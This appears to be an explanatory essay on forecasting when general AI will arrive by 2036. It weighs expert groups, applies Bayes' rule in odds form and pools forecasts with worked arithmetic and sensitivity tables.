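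Agreement counts only when the experts reached their views at least partly on their own. A guru with a thousand obedient followers is one source, not a thousand and one. Goldman proves this with probabilities. If expert A has already endorsed a claim, the extra support from expert B is

*P*(B agrees, if A is right) / *P*(B agrees, if A is wrong)

Suppose B agrees with A 80% of the time whether or not A is right. The ratio is 1, so B's agreement doesn't change the odds that A's claim is true. If B agrees 80% of the time when A is right and 40% of the time when A is wrong, the ratio is 2, so B's agreement doubles those odds.

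Credentials are a form of agreement too, because established experts award them. An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to notice, because everyone the layperson might ask has it.

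Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A layperson can see that an expert who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something, even without understanding the expert's method.

Other philosophers object that applying these tests well also takes expertise. The objection is fair for judging arguments and partly fair for judging track records, since someone has to decide whether skill at forecasting benchmark scores is good evidence of skill at forecasting general AI. It applies less to checking funding or whether a predicted event happened.

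### Four groups of forecasters

The leaders of AI companies can see models that nobody outside has tried, and Sarma and colleagues note that some of them expect AGI within one to four years. But they also use such expectations to raise money, which is a strong reason to discount their forecasts. Their record is mixed. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, but in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled predictions had come true by September. The failed predictions include one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

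Academic researchers have the strongest credentials and, on average, less money at stake. Their early forecasts were more accurate than their recent ones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with later events and judged them "just right" overall. The 2024 survey's forecast for when AI would solve a major mathematical problem was about thirty years too late.

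Superforecasters have proven skill and little reason to favour either answer, but AI has been a weak subject for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four measures of AI progress, while specialists in the field gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, partly because specialists were less accurate on green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

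Specialist forecasters such as the AI Futures Project do best on arguments, because they publish their models and say where the models went wrong. They have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, and later raised this to about 75%. Their model then badly underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by November 2026. They also have an interest in early dates, though not a financial one. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post that forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent.

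The specialists have predicted recent AI progress better than the expert panel has. But the panel includes more people with more varied views, and it relies less on data from one company. A good recent record also deserves only limited weight. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it didn't help identify whose long-range views were right. A non-specialist can reasonably start by giving the panel and the specialists equal weight, or by giving either one up to three times the weight of the other.

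### Two people who tried it

In the early 2020s Ben Snodin, who claimed no special expertise, spent about 40 hours estimating when AGI would arrive. He made one forecast from his own reasoning and another by averaging other people's, including Davidson's prior, the 2016 survey of researchers, and the views of individuals who expected AGI notably early or late. He gave his own forecast 20% of the weight and the average 80%, which produced a 7% chance of AGI by 2030 and 17% by 2040. Interpolating between those figures, and adjusting for the years that have since passed without AGI, gives a chance of about 10% for the decade to December 2036.

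Snodin called his numbers extremely fragile and said the choice of outside forecasts was one of the most important inputs. Nearly all of those forecasts came from a single community. One reader objected that he had given 10% of the weight to people with early dates and 10% to people with late ones merely because such people existed, without asking who reasoned well. Another problem raised in the discussion was that his definition of AGI required it to do only "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks as well as people, while some of his sources probably had a harder target in mind. He concluded that his AGI dates should be somewhat later.

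In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. A straight line between the last two dates gives about 55% by the end of 2036, assuming no nuclear war or international pause. Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough in some sense, and that its remaining faults, such as confusion and poor awareness of its situation, are shrinking about as fast as its time horizon is growing. He would expect later dates if AI can't learn continuously on the job, or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows research. He also leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is wrong about everything.

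Alexander's account is useful because he states which way each argument should move the date. But he co-wrote *AI 2027* and says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with its more cautious members. Someone who counts his 55% alongside the group's forecast is therefore partly counting the same opinion twice.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

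new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Davidson's formula gives a 5.6% chance of general AI in the next ten years if it had a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in its first year of research. That is odds of 0.056/0.944, or about 0.059. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 40% chance of AI proving famous conjectures by 2026 if general AI is less than ten years away, and a 2% chance if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is 40/2, or 20. The new odds are 0.059 × 20, or about 1.19, and the probability is 1.19/2.19, or 54%.

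| Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 2.6% | From a prior of 5.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 20 | 35% | 54% |
| 100 | 73% | 86% |

A likelihood ratio of 20 is strong evidence. For comparison, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a change of mind that its author considered large. After seeing AI complete big software engineering ("SWE") projects, the author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2.

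An expected event that fails to happen is also evidence. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by the summer of 2025, but it reached only a little over two hours. Although progress was still faster than its historical rate, the shortfall was evidence against the most rapid scenarios. A forecaster who considered only the faster rate would have raised their probability of general AI within ten years too much.

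### Counting each piece of evidence once

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. Suppose a forecaster gives a ratio of 10 to AI's proofs in mathematics and another 10 to its progress in programming. Their product is 100, which raises her estimate from 5.6% to 86%. But both advances came largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so once she knows about the proofs, the progress in programming is much less surprising. Its ratio might be only 2. The product is then 20, and her estimate is 54%.

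Forecasters' opinions overlap in the same way. Mowshowitz describes how the AI Futures Project, the researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel all reconsidered their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. If all three changed their dates because of METR's estimate, a reader who already uses that estimate should hardly change her own probability when she hears about them.

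*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) suggests that forecasters often revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. Among the forecasters it tracks, only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been responding correctly to the same events, or partly to one another. Either way, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

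### An illustrative estimate

The numbers below illustrate the method, and readers can replace any they disagree with. The first input is 18%, from the lower part of the range that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel supports after a small correction for the panel's caution. The second is 90%, for forecasters who extend recent trends. This figure is an assumption, because Lifland and colleagues published none for 2036. But people who think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 can hardly give general AI by 2036 a much lower probability, unless they expect a long pause.

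Neither group was forecasting exactly this target: the panel's covers nearly all desk work, and the trend forecasters' covers only one science.

One way to pool the two is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

- The odds for 18% are 0.18/0.82 = 0.22, with a natural logarithm of −1.52.
- The odds for 90% are 0.90/0.10 = 9, with a natural logarithm of 2.20.
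- The average of the logarithms is 0.34, which corresponds to odds of 1.41 and a probability of 58%.

An ordinary average gives 54%, so the choice of averaging method matters little here. But replacing 90% with 99% raises the ordinary average to about 59% and the log-odds average to 82%, so entering 99% requires a good reason.

The last step is to multiply the pooled 58% by the chance that general AI also reaches a desktop in time. If that chance is 70%, the result is about 41%. A 70% chance is reasonable if general AI first runs in a data centre around 2028. If its arrival is equally likely in each year up to 2036, 50% is a better figure and the estimate falls to 29%. Multiplying each group's number by 70% before pooling gives 33% instead of 41%, so the second digit of "41%" means very little.

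The estimates for programming and science offer a rough check. If AI has a 75% chance of matching skilled scientists, and a 90% chance of matching programmers if it does, the chance of both is 68%, or 47% after applying the hardware factor. This is close enough to be reassuring, but it doesn't belong in the average because it uses much the same evidence as the trend forecasters.

### Why the prior stays out of the average

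The pooled figure leaves out Davidson's 5.6% because that prior is a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at what AI can do. Both groups of forecasters know about the seventy years of failure and have also seen the later evidence, so averaging in the prior would count the failures again and discount part of what researchers have learned since. Including it as a third opinion would lower the pooled figure from 58% to 33%, and the final estimate from 41% to 23%.

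The prior is more useful for checking how strong the evidence must be to support each forecast. Going from 5.6% to the panel's 18% takes a likelihood ratio of about 4, meaning that the events of the past two years were about four times as likely if general AI is within ten years as if it is further away. Reaching the pooled 58% takes a ratio of about 24, and reaching 90% takes about 150. These ratios are rough because the definitions of general AI differ. A reader who thinks the ratio is only about 4 would agree with the panel. To agree with the trend forecasters, she has to believe that these events would have been very unlikely if general AI were still more than ten years away.

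### A strict and a loose definition

The strict column below combines the strict readings of programming, science (with laboratory work) and hardware, including a desktop version that outsiders can run. The loose column combines the loose readings. The inputs to both columns are again only judgements.

| | Strict | Central | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| Trend forecasters | 60% | 90% | 95% |
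| Pooled | 27% | 58% | 78% |
| Hardware factor | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Estimate | 13% | 41% | 70% |

Two people could agree about everything that will happen in AI and still report 13% and 70% because they define general AI differently. It helps to compare definitions before comparing numbers.

With the central definition fixed, changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Input | Low setting | Estimate | High setting | Estimate |
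|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two groups | 3 to 1 for the panel | 25% | 3 to 1 for the trend forecasters | 55% |
| Hardware factor | 50% | 29% | 90% | 53% |
| Trend forecasters | 60% | 26% | 95% | 47% |
| Expert panel | 8% | 33% | 40% | 50% |

The answer depends most on how much weight each group gets, ranging from 13% for someone who trusts only the panel to 63% for someone who trusts only the trend forecasters. An hour of checking the two groups' records will therefore probably improve the estimate more than an hour of refining the panel's 18%. The hardware factor has the next-largest effect, and new tests on ordinary gaming cards can improve it every few months.

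### Writing the justification

A good justification for the estimate fits in a paragraph. It gives the number with a range, the definition of general AI used, the main inputs and their sources, the weakest point in the reasoning, and what would change the forecaster's mind.

I put the chance at about 40%, though anything from 25% to 55% seems reasonable to me. By general AI I mean software that runs on one gaming desktop by December 2036 and matches skilled programmers, and skilled scientists at the thinking part of their work. A broad expert panel's forecasts imply about 18% for software that does a wider range of work in a data centre. Forecasters who extend recent trends seem to imply about 90%. I weight the two groups equally, because the trend forecasters have the better recent record but depend heavily on data from one company. The geometric mean of their odds gives 58%, which I multiply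 by a 70% chance that the software will run on a desktop by the deadline. I am least sure how much to trust each group. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would raise my estimate to nearly 70%, and I would lower it to about 25% if none appears that year.

Readers can check the last sentence with arithmetic, because today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 65% and 10% for the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has an overall probability of 37.5%. If one arrives, general AI in a data centre by 2036 is nearly certain, say 97%, and multiplying by the hardware factor gives 68%. If none arrives, the estimate is 25%. The weighted average is 0.375 × 68% + 0.625 × 25%, or about 41%, so the paragraph is consistent.

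Other observations would justify smaller changes to the number. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking late dates if AI can finish software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. AI is already near the software threshold on tidy test tasks, so success on companies' own projects would be more informative. The number should also rise if AI produces open-ended research that expert reviewers accept as good work, especially outside mathematics, or if a model that runs on a gaming graphics card stays within a year of the best models on private tests.

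The estimate should fall if, for a year or two, the time horizon on real projects takes more than about nine months to double, or if models keep failing to choose good research questions while their other scores rise. If small models drop more than two years behind the frontier, the hardware factor should come down. A long pause in AI development would lower the estimate too. A benchmark record that continues the trend should hardly change the estimate, because the trend forecasters already assumed more such records when they arrived at 90%.
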